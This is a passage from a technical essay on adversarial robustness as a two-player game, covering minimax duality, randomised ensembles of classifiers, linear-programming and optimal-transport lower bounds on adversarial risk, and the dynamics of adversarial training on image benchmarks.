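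$$\inf_{\mu}\,\max_{Q \in \mathcal A_\varepsilon(P)} \mathbb E_{\theta\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\,L(\theta,x,y) \;=\; \max_{Q \in \mathcal A_\varepsilon(P)}\,\inf_{\mu}\, \mathbb E_{\theta\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\,L(\theta,x,y).$$

The left side is the lowest adversarial risk that a randomised defender can approach. The right side is the dual problem, and its value is the most damage an attacker can guarantee without seeing the defender's choice. The theorem is strong duality for this game.

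The assumptions are mild. The inputs and weights must belong to suitable metric spaces, such as spaces of ordinary vectors. The loss must be measurable, lie between 0 and some fixed maximum, and be upper semicontinuous in the input for fixed weights. Upper semicontinuity means that the loss at a point is at least as high as any limit of the losses at inputs approaching it. This ensures that the attacker can reach a point where the loss is highest. The zero-one loss meets these conditions for networks with continuous activation functions if ties count as errors. Cross-entropy has no maximum in general, but it does if weights and pixels stay within closed, bounded ranges.

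The attacker's optimum always exists. The defender's optimum exists if the set of weights is compact and the loss is lower (rather than upper) semicontinuous in the weights. The zero-one loss with ties counted as errors generally isn't lower semicontinuous when the weights vary continuously. For this loss, the theorem guarantees mixtures whose risk is arbitrarily close to the game's value, but there may be no mixture that attains it.

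Pixels and weights take only finitely many values on a computer, so von Neumann's original theorem already gives the equality for a finite dataset. But the matrix would be too large to write down, because ten 32-bit weights have about $2\times10^{96}$ possible settings and each would need its own column.

### Why mixing makes the game linear

It may seem odd that a network's loss can be badly non-convex in its weights while the game still has no duality gap. The reason is that the defender in the theorem doesn't adjust weights. The defender adjusts the probabilities of different weight settings, and expected loss is linear in probabilities. If $\mu$ is a mixture $t\mu_1 + (1-t)\mu_2$, then for any fixed $Q$

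$$\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\,L = t\,\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\mu_1,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\,L + (1-t)\,\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\mu_2,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\,L,$$

however complicated $L$ is as a function of $\theta$. The loss of each network is just a number in a table, as it was for the two-model game.

The three-point example shows the difference between mixing models and averaging their weights. Both classifiers predict +1 when $wx - 1/2$ is positive, with $w=-1$ for $f_1$ and $w=1$ for $f_2$. The model with $w=0$ always predicts −1 and has an adversarial risk of 1/2, while the model with $w=2$ has a risk of 1. An even mixture of these two models has a risk of 3/4, since under attack both are wrong on the outer points but only the $w=2$ model is wrong on the middle one. Averaging their weights gives $w=1$, which is $f_2$ and has a risk of 1. This is higher than 3/4, the average of the risks at $w=0$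 and $w=2$, so the risk is not a convex function of $w$.

For a fixed mixture, the attacker picks the worst $Q$, so the adversarial risk is a maximum of linear functions of the mixing probabilities and is therefore convex. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) show in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* that, for a finite set of models, the risk is also piecewise linear. Their result holds for any classifiers, including deep networks, and any closed and bounded set of perturbations. Finding the best mixture of four given networks is therefore a convex problem with four unknowns, but solving it requires computing the worst perturbation for each mixture considered.

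Meunier and colleagues show that the duality gap is also zero for deterministic defenders if the loss is convex in the parameters and the set of parameters is convex. They place little emphasis on this result because earlier work had proved that no convex loss is a good substitute for the zero-one loss under attack.

### From an equality to a bound

Strong duality guarantees that the optimal values of the attacker's and defender's problems are equal, but it doesn't compute them. Bounding them still requires finding a best response to one player's strategy. If the defender plays a mixture of models, the best response is the worst perturbation of each input, which Meunier and colleagues note is usually NP-hard to find. If the attacker plays a perturbed data distribution, the best response is the model with the lowest loss, and finding it requires training a network to a global optimum and knowing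 that the optimum is global.

In practice people run a search in both cases, so the results are not bounds, and neither is the final loss of adversarial training. Even if the two numbers agreed, they would prove nothing about the game's value. Algorithms that look for the optimal mixture have the same problem. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* that the method Meunier and colleagues used for networks with continuous weights is a heuristic and is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium.

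Even an exact value of the game for one dataset may be far from the value for a very similar one. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) gives a three-class example in which the optimal adversarial risk is 2/3 for one dataset but 1/3 for every dataset in a sequence that approaches it. Someone who computes the value on a sample therefore needs a further argument before drawing any conclusion about the population.

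### Who gets the guarantee

Even if all of that were solved and a defender had a mixture with a proven adversarial risk of $r$, the guarantee would hold only while the attacker can't see which classifier was drawn, as in the two-model game. If the attacker sees the draw, the risk rises to the average of the classifiers' own adversarial risks, which is 1 in the three-point example. Research on strategic classification, where people adjust their own features to get a loan or a job, models the two cases separately. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) studies the case in which people see the drawn classifier before they respond.

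Keeping the draw secret may not be enough if the attacker can try again. Suppose the defender draws afresh for each query and the attacker needs only one success. On the middle point each attempt works with probability 1/2, so at least one of five attempts works with probability 31/32. Counting the outer points, the attacker succeeds on about 98% of the data. If the defender draws once and keeps the result, two attempts are enough, one to the left and one to the right. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, argue for this kind of reason that defences should avoid randomness where possible if the attacker knows how they work. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, reply that they are interested in expected accuracy, the average over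 many predictions. Which view applies depends on whether a single failure would be disastrous.

 For a spam filter the long-run average may be the right measure. For a system that opens a door, one success is enough.

The mixture's guarantee does imply something about its members, but not much. If the defender uses model $i$ with probability $\alpha_i$, an attacker can aim at that model alone and ignore the rest. The mixture's risk $r$ is therefore at least $\alpha_i$ times the risk of model $i$, which gives

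$$R(\theta_i) \le \frac{r}{\alpha_i}.$$

If an even mixture of two networks had a proven risk of 0.05, each network would have a risk of at most 0.10. For the three-point example, the formula gives a bound of 1.5, which is uninformative because risk cannot exceed 1. The bound gets weaker as the number of models grows.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an example in which a mixture of classifiers has an adversarial risk of 0 even though every classifier in it has a risk of 1. The data consist of a single point, and the defender has infinitely many linear classifiers. Each classifier's boundary touches the ball around the point in exactly one place, in a different direction for each classifier. An attacker who knows the classifier moves the point to that place and wins. But if the defender draws the direction at random from a continuous distribution, any place the attacker picks defeats at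 most one classifier, which is drawn with probability zero.

### When mixing helps

For two models, Dbouk and Shanbhag give an exact answer. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be their adversarial risks, and let $p$ be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either model but not both with the same perturbation. The even mixture has a risk of

$$\tfrac12(\eta_1 + \eta_2 - p).$$

The even mixture beats the better of the two models exactly when $p > |\eta_1 - \eta_2|$. Otherwise, the defender should always use the better model. No other weighting improves on these two options. In the three-point example, $\eta_1 = \eta_2 = 1$ and $p = 1/2$, which again gives 3/4. With real networks, $p$ tends to be small because a perturbation that fools one model often fools another.

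This kind of arithmetic can expose an attack that was too weak. Pinot and colleagues proved that in their penalised game some mixture always beats any given deterministic classifier, and they built one for CIFAR-10. It used an adversarially trained network 80% of the time and a second network, trained on adversarial examples against the first, 20% of the time. They reported 55% accuracy under attack at radius 8/255, against 42% for adversarial training alone. According to Dbouk and Shanbhag, the second network has an adversarial risk of 1. Suppose the first is as robust as the adversarially trained baseline, so that an attacker can fool it on at least 58% of images. An attacker who targets the first network on those images and the second on the rest causes an expected error of at least

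$$0.58 \times 0.8 + 0.42 \times 0.2 \approx 0.55.$$

The mixture's robust accuracy would then be at most about 45%, ten points below the reported figure. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), Dbouk and Shanbhag had already broken this defence with an attack designed for mixtures. Pinot and colleagues had said clearly that their method provided no certified accuracy.

Later mixtures have held up better, though with smaller gains. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained four ResNet-18 networks, a standard image architecture, to complement one another. Choosing one at random gave 52.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their attack, compared with 48.7% for a single adversarially trained network. A conventional ensemble, which runs four networks and combines their scores, reached almost the same accuracy but needed four times the computation. On this evidence, the main benefit of randomising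 is that it takes less computation than a conventional ensemble. These accuracies were measured under attack and do not certify robustness.

For tasks with two classes, there is a theoretical reason to expect little more. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that for any randomised classifier, some deterministic one does at least as well, up to an arbitrarily small difference. The deterministic classifier predicts +1 wherever the randomised one does so with probability above some threshold. In the three-point example, the even mixture predicts +1 with probability 1/2 in the two outer regions and never in between. A threshold below 1/2 gives a classifier that predicts +1 in both outer regions and has a risk of 1, while a threshold of 1/2 or more gives one that always predicts −1 and has a risk of 1/2. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the risk is 3/4, the same as the mixture's. Since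 this average never exceeds the mixture's risk, some threshold must do at least about as well.

This turns a guarantee for a mixture into one for a new, fixed classifier, but someone still has to find the right threshold. A simple majority vote doesn't always work. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proposes making noise-based defences deterministic by fixing several random draws in advance and taking their majority vote. With any odd number of draws from $f_1$ and $f_2$, the vote reproduces whichever classifier was drawn more often, and the risk is 1 again.

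The threshold result also shows that, with two classes, mixing helps a defender only if the available classifiers leave out some union or intersection of their positive regions. Otherwise, the best deterministic classifier matches the best finite mixture. The positive regions of $f_1$ and $f_2$ don't overlap, so their intersection is empty and corresponds to the classifier that always predicts −1, which the original pair lacked. A ReLU network can form the union or intersection for two other networks by computing the larger or smaller of their outputs, but the combined network is bigger.

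With more than two classes, randomising can help even when the defender may use any classifier. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five equally likely points in a ring, each with its own class. The attacker can move any two neighbours to a common input, but no other pair. A deterministic classifier can protect only one of any two neighbours, so it protects at most two of the five points and its risk is at least 3/5. A randomised classifier can choose between two neighbours' classes with equal probability at any input they can both be moved to. It is then right half the time on every point under attack, for a risk of 1/2.

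A dual argument shows that 1/2 is the best possible. Let $c_i$ be the probability that the classifier is right on point $i$ under the worst perturbation. At an input that two neighbours share, the probabilities of their labels can't sum to more than 1, so $c_i + c_{i+1} \le 1$. Multiplying each of the five inequalities by 1/2 and adding them gives $c_1 + \dots + c_5 \le 5/2$, so the average is at most 1/2.

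The gap can be much larger. Suppose there are $K$ equally likely points with different classes, and the attacker can move any two of them to a common point but never three. A deterministic classifier can protect only one, so its risk is $1 - 1/K$, while the randomised optimum stays at 1/2. With ten classes, the risks are 0.9 and 0.5. This construction works for perturbations measured by Euclidean distance but not for the pixel-by-pixel threat model, where balls that overlap in pairs always share a common point. Rings like the one above are still possible there, and more elaborate versions again push the gap arbitrarily close to 1/2. All of these cases need differently labelled points within $2\varepsilon$ of each other. If a dataset has no such pair, some deterministic classifier already has zero adversarial risk on it, so randomising cannot reduce the risk further.

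## What can an attack strategy prove about every possible classifier?

The dual argument for the ring of five points works on any finite dataset. If an attacker can move differently labelled points to the same input, a classifier has to divide its probability between their labels there. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) turned this observation into a linear program in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification …*. Each feasible solution of the program's dual describes an attack that gives a lower bound on the adversarial risk of every classifier.

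### The conflict program

The data are finitely many labelled points. Point $v$ has probability $p_v$, and the attacker can move it anywhere in a set $N(v)$, such as a ball of radius $\varepsilon$. The classifier may randomise, so at each input it gives every class a probability. Its chance of classifying $v$ correctly under the worst perturbation is $q_v$, the lowest probability it gives the correct class anywhere in $N(v)$. The classifier's robust accuracy is $\sum_v p_v q_v$.

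A group of points is in conflict if they all have different classes and their sets $N(v)$ share a common input. At that input the classifier's probabilities sum to 1, so the values $q_v$ in the group can sum to at most 1. If we draw the data points as vertices, two conflicting points form an edge, and a larger conflicting group forms a hyperedge, which is an edge that joins more than two vertices. A single point counts as a hyperedge too, which gives $q_v \le 1$. The best possible robust accuracy is then the optimum of

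$$\text{maximise } \sum_v p_v q_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{v \in e} q_v \le 1 \text{ for every hyperedge } e,\quad q \ge 0.$$

Every classifier satisfies these constraints. Conversely, every $q$ that satisfies them can be achieved by a classifier. At an input $x$, give each class a probability equal to the largest $q_v$ among the points of that class that the attacker can move to $x$. The points that supply these values can all reach $x$ and have different classes, so they form a hyperedge and their values sum to at most 1. Any leftover probability can go to any class. The resulting classifier is right on each $v$ with probability at least $q_v$, wherever the attacker moves it.

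Here the vector $q$ gives a bound that covers all classifiers, so the bound can't fail because someone left a model off the list, as it could in the matrix games of the last section.

### A cover of the data is an attack

The dual program gives each hyperedge a weight $z_e$:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_e z_e \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{e \ni v} z_e \ge p_v \text{ for every point } v,\quad z \ge 0.$$

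The weights have to cover the data, in the sense that the hyperedges containing a point carry at least that point's probability between them. Weak duality again takes one line:

$$\sum_v p_v q_v \;\le\; \sum_v \sum_{e \ni v} z_e\, q_v \;=\; \sum_e z_e \sum_{v \in e} q_v \;\le\; \sum_e z_e.$$

A cover with total weight $c$ therefore proves that every classifier has adversarial risk at least $1 - c$, even if the cover is not optimal.

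The same weights define an attack that requires knowing the data but not the classifier. For each hyperedge $e$, the attacker picks one input that all the points in $e$ can reach. If the weights of the hyperedges containing $v$ sum to exactly $p_v$, the attacker moves $v$ to the input for $e$ with probability $z_e/p_v$. If they sum to more than $p_v$, the attacker can scale them down first. Each class in $e$ then contributes an amount $z_e$ of data at that input. Since the classifier's probabilities there sum to 1, it classifies at most $z_e$ of this data correctly.

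In the three-point dataset from the last section, the middle point has probability 1/2 and each outer point has probability 1/4. The middle point conflicts with both outer points, which share a label and so don't conflict with each other. The program is to maximise $\tfrac12 q_0 + \tfrac14 q_- + \tfrac14 q_+$ subject to $q_0 + q_- \le 1$ and $q_0 + q_+ \le 1$. A classifier that is always right on the middle point scores 1/2, and so does one that is always right on both outer points. In the dual, a weight of 1/4 on each edge covers the probability of every point, and the weights sum to 1/2. The two programs have the same value, so no classifier has a risk below 1/2.

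An attack can force every classifier to make mistakes only if it makes differently labelled points coincide. The matching attack does this by moving the outer points inwards to −1/2 and +1/2 and sending the middle point to one or the other by a coin toss. Both inputs then hold equal amounts of the two labels, so any prediction there is right half the time. Choosing between Left and Right by a coin toss gives $f_1$ and $f_2$ an error of 3/4 each, but it doesn't force every classifier to make mistakes. It puts the outer points at 0 and the middle point at −1 or +1, so a classifier that predicts +1 at 0 and −1 at both ends would make none.

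### When three classes meet

Now take three equally likely points, each with its own class. If their balls overlap in pairs but have no input common to all three, a weight of 1/6 on each edge covers each point with 1/3, for a total of 1/2. Setting every $q_v$ to 1/2 attains this, so the lowest possible loss is 1/2. If all three balls share an input, a single weight of 1/3 on the hyperedge is enough. The classifier is then right at most a third of the time, and the lowest loss is 2/3. (Dai and colleagues print the highest correct probabilities in this example as if they were losses, which gives 1/3 in the second case instead of 2/3.)

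A small movement of the data can change which case applies. With Euclidean balls, each pair of corners of an equilateral triangle conflicts when the sides are at most $2\varepsilon$, but all three balls meet only when the sides are at most about $1.73\varepsilon$. The jump from 2/3 to 1/3 in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* has a similar cause. In that example, three balls meet at a single input, and moving one point outwards by any amount removes its conflicts with both of the others. A classifier can then always classify that point and one of the other two correctly.

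### Two classes and optimal transport

With two classes, no hyperedge contains more than two points, so the problem becomes one of matching. Suppose each class has $k$ equally likely points. If the attacker can form $M$ disjoint conflicting pairs, each with one point from each class, every classifier gets at least one point in each pair wrong and has a loss of at least $M/(2k)$. By the König–Egerváry theorem, the largest possible $M$ gives the exact minimum loss, and a deterministic classifier attains it.

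For general distributions the counterpart of matching is optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved the result for two equally common classes, and Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, gave a simpler proof of a very similar one. Moving a unit of probability costs nothing over a distance of up to $2\varepsilon$ and 1 over anything longer. If $D_\varepsilon$ is the lowest total cost of moving the distribution of one class, $P_-$, onto that of the other, $P_+$, the lowest adversarial risk is

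$$R^* = \tfrac12\big(1 - D_\varepsilon(P_-, P_+)\big).$$

In the three-point dataset, every move has length 1, which is less than $2\varepsilon = 2$, so the cost is 0 and $R^*$ is 1/2 again.

The formula also covers continuous data. Let the two classes follow bell curves on a line with means −2 and 2 and standard deviation 1, and let $\varepsilon = 1$. With no attacker, a classifier that splits the line at 0 is wrong 2.3% of the time. An attacker who shifts each class by 1 towards the other makes every classifier wrong at least 15.9% of the time, and the split at 0 achieves this minimum. Bhagoji and colleagues show that a linear classifier is still optimal under attack for bell curves in many dimensions if the two classes have the same covariance and opposite means. Its direction can depend on $\varepsilon$, so the best classifier under attack may differ from the best one without an attack.

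### The same constraints with other losses

Networks usually train on cross-entropy rather than zero-one loss. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) keeps the constraints of the two-class program but minimises $-\sum_v p_v \log q_v$ instead. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends the approach to any number of classes and a broad family of convex losses.

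On the three-point dataset, the zero-one program has many optimal solutions, but the cross-entropy program has only one, with every $q_v$ equal to 1/2. The lowest possible cross-entropy loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Since $-\log q$ is never less than $1 - q$, the earlier bound of 0.5 also holds for cross-entropy, but it is loose. For three classes that meet at one input, the lowest possible loss is 0.67 for zero-one and $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ for cross-entropy.

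### How far trained models are from the optimum

Most experiments with these bounds limit the attacker by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, rather than by the largest change to any pixel. Bhagoji and colleagues used 2,000 training images per class, comparing the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. They computed the optimal loss by matching and compared it with the loss of adversarially trained networks under projected gradient descent. The gap between the two losses grew with the radius, and on CIFAR-10 training stopped converging beyond a radius of 1.5.

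The gap is wider with three classes. Dai and colleagues used the digits 1, 4 and 7 from MNIST and planes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10, with 1,000 training images per class. They trained networks with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that adds a penalty when a perturbation changes the network's output. They measured the loss with APGD, a version of projected gradient descent from AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, the trained network had a loss of about 0.6 at a radius where the optimal loss is near 0, compared with 0.67 for answering "ship" every time.

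Poor generalisation can't explain the gap, because the researchers measured the loss on the training images. Nor can a weak attack, since a stronger one would only widen the gap. Larger networks helped at radius 1, the smallest radius tested, but hardly at all beyond that. The researchers also tried removing the images that even an optimal classifier can't always get right, but at radius 3 this raised the loss on the full CIFAR-10 training set from 0.57 to 0.64.

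They then looked up the best certified models of the time on a public leaderboard. For CIFAR-10 with all ten classes, the certified loss was 0.6 at radius 1.0 and 0.8 at radius 2.0, while the lower bound for any classifier was 0 at both. The bounds are 0 because the images are far apart. Two images conflict at radius 2 only if they are at most 4 apart, and a CIFAR-10 image is on average more than 8 away from the nearest image of another class. For MNIST, the certified losses were 0.27 at radius 1.52 and 0.44 at radius 2.0, again against a reported bound of 0. (The three-class calculation gives 0.0045 at radius 2, so that zero must be rounded.) The comparison with certified models is harder to interpret than the one with TRADES, because some of the gap may come from loose certificates rather than vulnerable models.

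### Too many hyperedges

Ten classes of 5,000 images each have about $10^{37}$ subsets that could be hyperedges, so Dai and colleagues leave out the large ones. Removing constraints can only raise the program's estimate of the best robust accuracy, so the program still gives a valid lower bound on the loss. García Trillos and García Trillos point out that the same shortcut is valid for other losses. Keeping only the pairs is equivalent to making the attacker tell the classifier two classes, one of which is correct.

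The shortcut barely weakens the bound at small radii. CIFAR-10 at radius 3 had 3 million conflicting triples and 10 million conflicting groups of four, but adding them did not change the bound. In the three-class problems, adding triples changed the bound only once the optimal loss was above 0.4.

To find out how far their lower bound might fall below the optimal loss, the researchers also computed an upper bound. In its simplest form, the method puts the points in random order and keeps each one that comes before all the points it conflicts with. No two of the kept points conflict, so some classifier gets all of them right. The upper and lower bounds are nearly equal at small radii, but the upper bound rises steeply from a radius of about 3.0 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10.

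Computing time is the tighter limit. For CIFAR-10 at radius 4, the program with pairs alone took about three minutes, the one with triples took nearly three hours, and the one with groups of four had not finished after a day. Two-class problems are much easier, and the specialised algorithm that Bhagoji and colleagues published in 2021 solves the cross-entropy version in tens of seconds.

### From a sample to the population

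These figures describe only the images in the dataset. When the optimal loss is 0, a lookup table can attain it by giving every input in a training image's ball that image's label. This table is perfectly robust on the training set but may be useless on a new photograph. Because the program does not account for generalisation, a bound near 0 is weak evidence that a good robust classifier could be learned from the data.

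A small sample also tends to make the problem look too easy. The risk of any fixed classifier on a random sample equals its true risk on average, but the program chooses the best classifier for that particular sample. The average result is therefore at or below the true optimum, although a single sample can land above it. The optimal losses for the three MNIST digits fit this pattern:

| Radius | All training images | 1,000 training images per class | 1,000 test images per class |
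|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.026 | 0.019 | 0.015 |
| 3.0 | 0.110 | 0.088 | 0.077 |
| 3.5 | 0.259 | 0.228 | 0.218 |

Pydi and Jog found an optimal risk of 0 for cats against dogs in CIFAR-10, even when the attacker may change every pixel by up to 40/255, five times the larger of the usual radii. They doubted that this would hold for the true distribution of images. To approximate that distribution, they centered Gaussian noise on each image, which raised the lower bound on the optimal risk at a Euclidean radius of 3 from 0 to 0.25. But they set the noise level at half the average distance between images of the two classes, and a bound for images that noisy need not hold for ordinary photographs.

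The newest work, *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, proves two central limit theorems about how much the optimum varies from sample to sample. One describes how the optimal risk on a sample varies around its own average, which may differ from the true optimum. The other is centred on the true optimum but applies to a smoothed version of the problem. The proofs also require the cost of moving a point to be a regular function of its destination. In the ball threat model, that cost jumps from zero to infinity at distance $\varepsilon$, so it isn't clear that these theorems give error bars for the figures above.

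### What the bound is good for

A lower bound cannot certify a trained network, because it doesn't limit how high the network's risk can be. The CIFAR-10 network with a loss of 0.6 satisfies the bound of 0, as would a perfect network. The primal solution $q$ does give an upper bound, but only on the risk of the classifier built from $q$, which is not the trained network.

The bound helps researchers judge whether a threat model is reasonable. On the three MNIST digits at radius 4, with 1,000 training images per class, the optimal loss is about 0.41, so a network with a loss of 0.45 on those images could reduce it by only about 0.04. At radius 2, nearly all of a 0.45 loss would be avoidable. Bhagoji and colleagues also trained on the optimal probabilities instead of hard labels, which improved convergence and generalisation at some radii.

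The bound can also help detect a bad evaluation. If someone reports a loss below it on the same data and threat model, their attack was not the strongest possible, as in the grey-image example. The dual solution gives a stronger attack, which moves each point to one of the shared inputs with the probabilities in the cover. This attack needs no gradients, and it causes an expected loss at least as high as the bound on any network.

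## Does adversarial training reach an equilibrium that carries a guarantee?

Adversarial training alternates between attacking a network and updating it. Old theorems address solving a zero-sum game by letting two players take turns in this way. Their guarantees apply to an average over all the rounds instead of the last network, and only if every attack is the best one available.

### Solving a matrix game by playing it

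Suppose each player in the two-model game always plays the best response to the other's last move. No pair of single choices is stable, so play cycles forever. Over many rounds the defender uses each model half the time. This even mix has a worst-case loss of 0.40, although a different mix would achieve 0.35.

George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951, in which each player responds to all of the opponent's past moves instead of only the last one. Julia Robinson proved the same year that the frequencies of the players' moves converge to optimal mixed strategies.

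In a related method, the defender shifts probability gradually towards the models that have done well so far, and the attacker answers each mixture with the best attack against it. Let $q_t$ be the defender's mixture in round $t$ and $p_t$ the attacker's answer. Write $\bar q$ and $\bar p$ for their averages over $T$ rounds, and $\bar\ell$ for the average loss. As before, $v(q)$ is the highest loss any attack inflicts on $q$, and $u(p)$ is the lowest loss any model suffers under $p$. The defender's regret $r_T$ is the amount by which $\bar\ell$ exceeds the loss of the best single model in hindsight, which is $u(\bar p)$. Then

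$$u(\bar p) \;\le\; V \;\le\; v(\bar q) \;\le\; \bar\ell \;=\; u(\bar p) + r_T.$$

The first two inequalities are weak duality. The third holds if each recorded loss is the true maximum, because $v$ is convex. The two averages then bracket the value to within $r_T$, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ under simple update rules. If each attack's loss falls short of the maximum by up to $\delta$, then $v(\bar q)$ can be as high as $\bar\ell + \delta$.

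The guarantee applies to the average mixture over all rounds. Reviewing this literature in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) point out that the strategies of individual rounds may never converge, even under update rules with vanishing regret. Adversarial training keeps only one network, but when the options are networks, the average is a mixture of every network trained along the way, all of which must be stored. Xie and colleagues call the storage needed by such methods prohibitive for datasets of medium size or larger.

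### An oracle for the attack

Meunier and colleagues avoid the storage problem by fixing $L$ networks in advance and adjusting only their probabilities, $\lambda$. The probabilities start out equal. In each of $T$ rounds an oracle, meaning a subroutine that the proof takes for granted, returns an attack on the current mixture. The algorithm measures every network's loss under that attack, lowers each probability in proportion to the loss, and moves to the nearest valid set of probabilities. Its guarantee is

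$$\min_{t \le T} R(\lambda_t) - R_L^* \;\le\; 2\delta + \frac{2M\sqrt L}{\sqrt T}.$$

On the training data, $R(\lambda_t)$ is the adversarial risk of the mixture in round $t$, and $R_L^*$ is the lowest adversarial risk that any mixture of the $L$ networks attains. $M$ is the highest possible loss, which is 1 for the zero-one loss. $\delta$ is the oracle's error. Under the attack the oracle returns, every network's loss must be within $\delta$ of its loss under some optimal attack on the mixture.

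Running more rounds can shrink the second term. With four networks and the zero-one loss, it is 0.04 after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after 160,000, though each round requires attacking the whole training set. More rounds do not reduce $2\delta$. Computing $\delta$ requires the losses under the optimal attack, and a gradient attack gives only the loss it reached. On the MNIST network where an attack missed nearly ten points of error, an oracle with the same shortfall would make $2\delta$ about 0.2. For a deep network too large for an exact solver, nobody knows $\delta$, so nobody can compute the bound. The bound also measures only the distance from the best mixture of these particular networks, all of which may be fragile.

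Meunier and colleagues also tried to do without the oracle. They draw $m$ random points from each ball and take a smoothed maximum over them, which approaches the true maximum as a parameter $\alpha$ goes to zero. The smoothing error is at most about $2\alpha|\log C|$, where $C$ is the share of the ball that near-optimal attacks occupy. The bound on the sampling error contains the factor $e^{M/\alpha}/\sqrt m$. This works in two dimensions, where 1,000 random points probably come close to the best attack. But if near-optimal attacks fill only a ten-millionth of the ball, as in the ten-coordinate example at the start, keeping the smoothing error to 0.1 requires $\alpha \approx 0.003$. With $M = 1$, $e^{M/\alpha}$ is then about $10^{140}$, and the sampling bound is uninformative until $m$ reaches roughly $10^{280}$.

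For CIFAR-10 they used a heuristic that trains the networks as well as the probabilities. It attacks the current mixture with ten gradient steps, updates one randomly chosen network on the attacked images, and occasionally adjusts the probabilities. They trained mixtures of one to four ResNet-18 networks at radius 8/255. The mixtures beat a single adversarially trained network by a little over one percentage point, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. Training took about four times as long with two networks as with one, and twelve times as long with four.

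The researchers measured these accuracies by attacking the models with a version of APGD adapted to mixtures, using 100 steps and five restarts. A gain of one point could therefore reflect either a better defence or an attack that is less effective against mixtures. They reported the better of two runs for each setting and acknowledged that precise conclusions were difficult because the experiments were resource-intensive.

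Xie and colleagues came closer to a theorem about trainable networks. Their attacker responds to the time-average of the defender's mixtures, much as in fictitious play. They prove that an idealised continuous-time version approaches an equilibrium at a rate of $1/T$, where $T$ is now the elapsed time. The theorem doesn't cover the approximations in the program they ran, which takes discrete steps, keeps a fixed number of networks and samples its attacks approximately.

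### Training that goes round in circles

A loop like the one in the two-model game can occur when training linear classifiers. Suppose a feature has mean 0.1 in class +1 and −0.1 in class −1, and an attacker can shift it by 0.3. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker lowers it in class +1 and raises it in class −1, so the means become −0.2 and 0.2. A defender who refits the classifier to the shifted data gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker then reverses direction, the means become 0.4 and −0.4, and refitting makes the weight positive again.

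Balcan and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - y\,w^\top x)$, and a penalty on large weights. They assume that the features are independent given the label and have opposite means in the two classes. They call a feature non-robust if its mean is no larger than $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, and show that its weight can't keep the same sign in two consecutive rounds. They also construct data on which the weights never converge if there are enough non-robust features and the penalty is strong enough.

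Yet this game has an equilibrium, and the classifier in it is robust. At equilibrium in the example, the attacker shifts the feature by only 0.1, which makes its mean zero in both classes. The feature is then useless to the defender, who gives it zero weight. Every shift does the same damage against a zero weight, so the attacker has no reason to change the shift. But the attacker also has no reason to choose 0.1 in the first place, which is why alternating best responses don't find the equilibrium.

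How much this says about real training is debatable. The defender in the theorem refits the model completely after each attack, whereas Mądry and colleagues take one small gradient step. For a linear classifier with an exact attack, such steps amount to subgradient descent on

$$\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\; 1 - y\,w^\top x + \varepsilon\|w\|_1)\big] + \tfrac{c}{2}\|w\|_2^2,$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. This function is convex, so the steps converge if their size shrinks suitably. Balcan and colleagues themselves recommend minimising it directly, and show that the solution puts no weight on non-robust features. The remedy depends on having a formula for the worst perturbation, which deep networks lack.

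*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) objects that theory of this kind covers only toy models and static players. It studies robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack on test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then declines as training continues. It attributes the decline to the cut upsetting the balance between the players, after which the defender starts to memorise non-robust features that don't help on new images. The paper considers this explanation close in spirit to the linear result, but leaves a theoretical analysis of the dynamics to future work.

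### When the loss stands in for the error

A defender can't train on the error count directly, because the error on each example is either 0 or 1 and has no useful gradient. Adversarial training instead has the defender minimise a surrogate, usually cross-entropy, while the attacker maximises it. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue that this surrogate is sound for the defender but not for the attacker. Cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, up to a constant factor, so minimising it limits the error, but an attacker can increase it without causing an error.

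Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can reach two inputs. At the first, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one rival 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each, so it predicts correctly with a cross-entropy of $-\log 0.11 \approx 2.21$. At the second, the correct class gets 0.49 and one rival gets 0.51, so the prediction is wrong even though the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore picks the first input and reports a failed attack.

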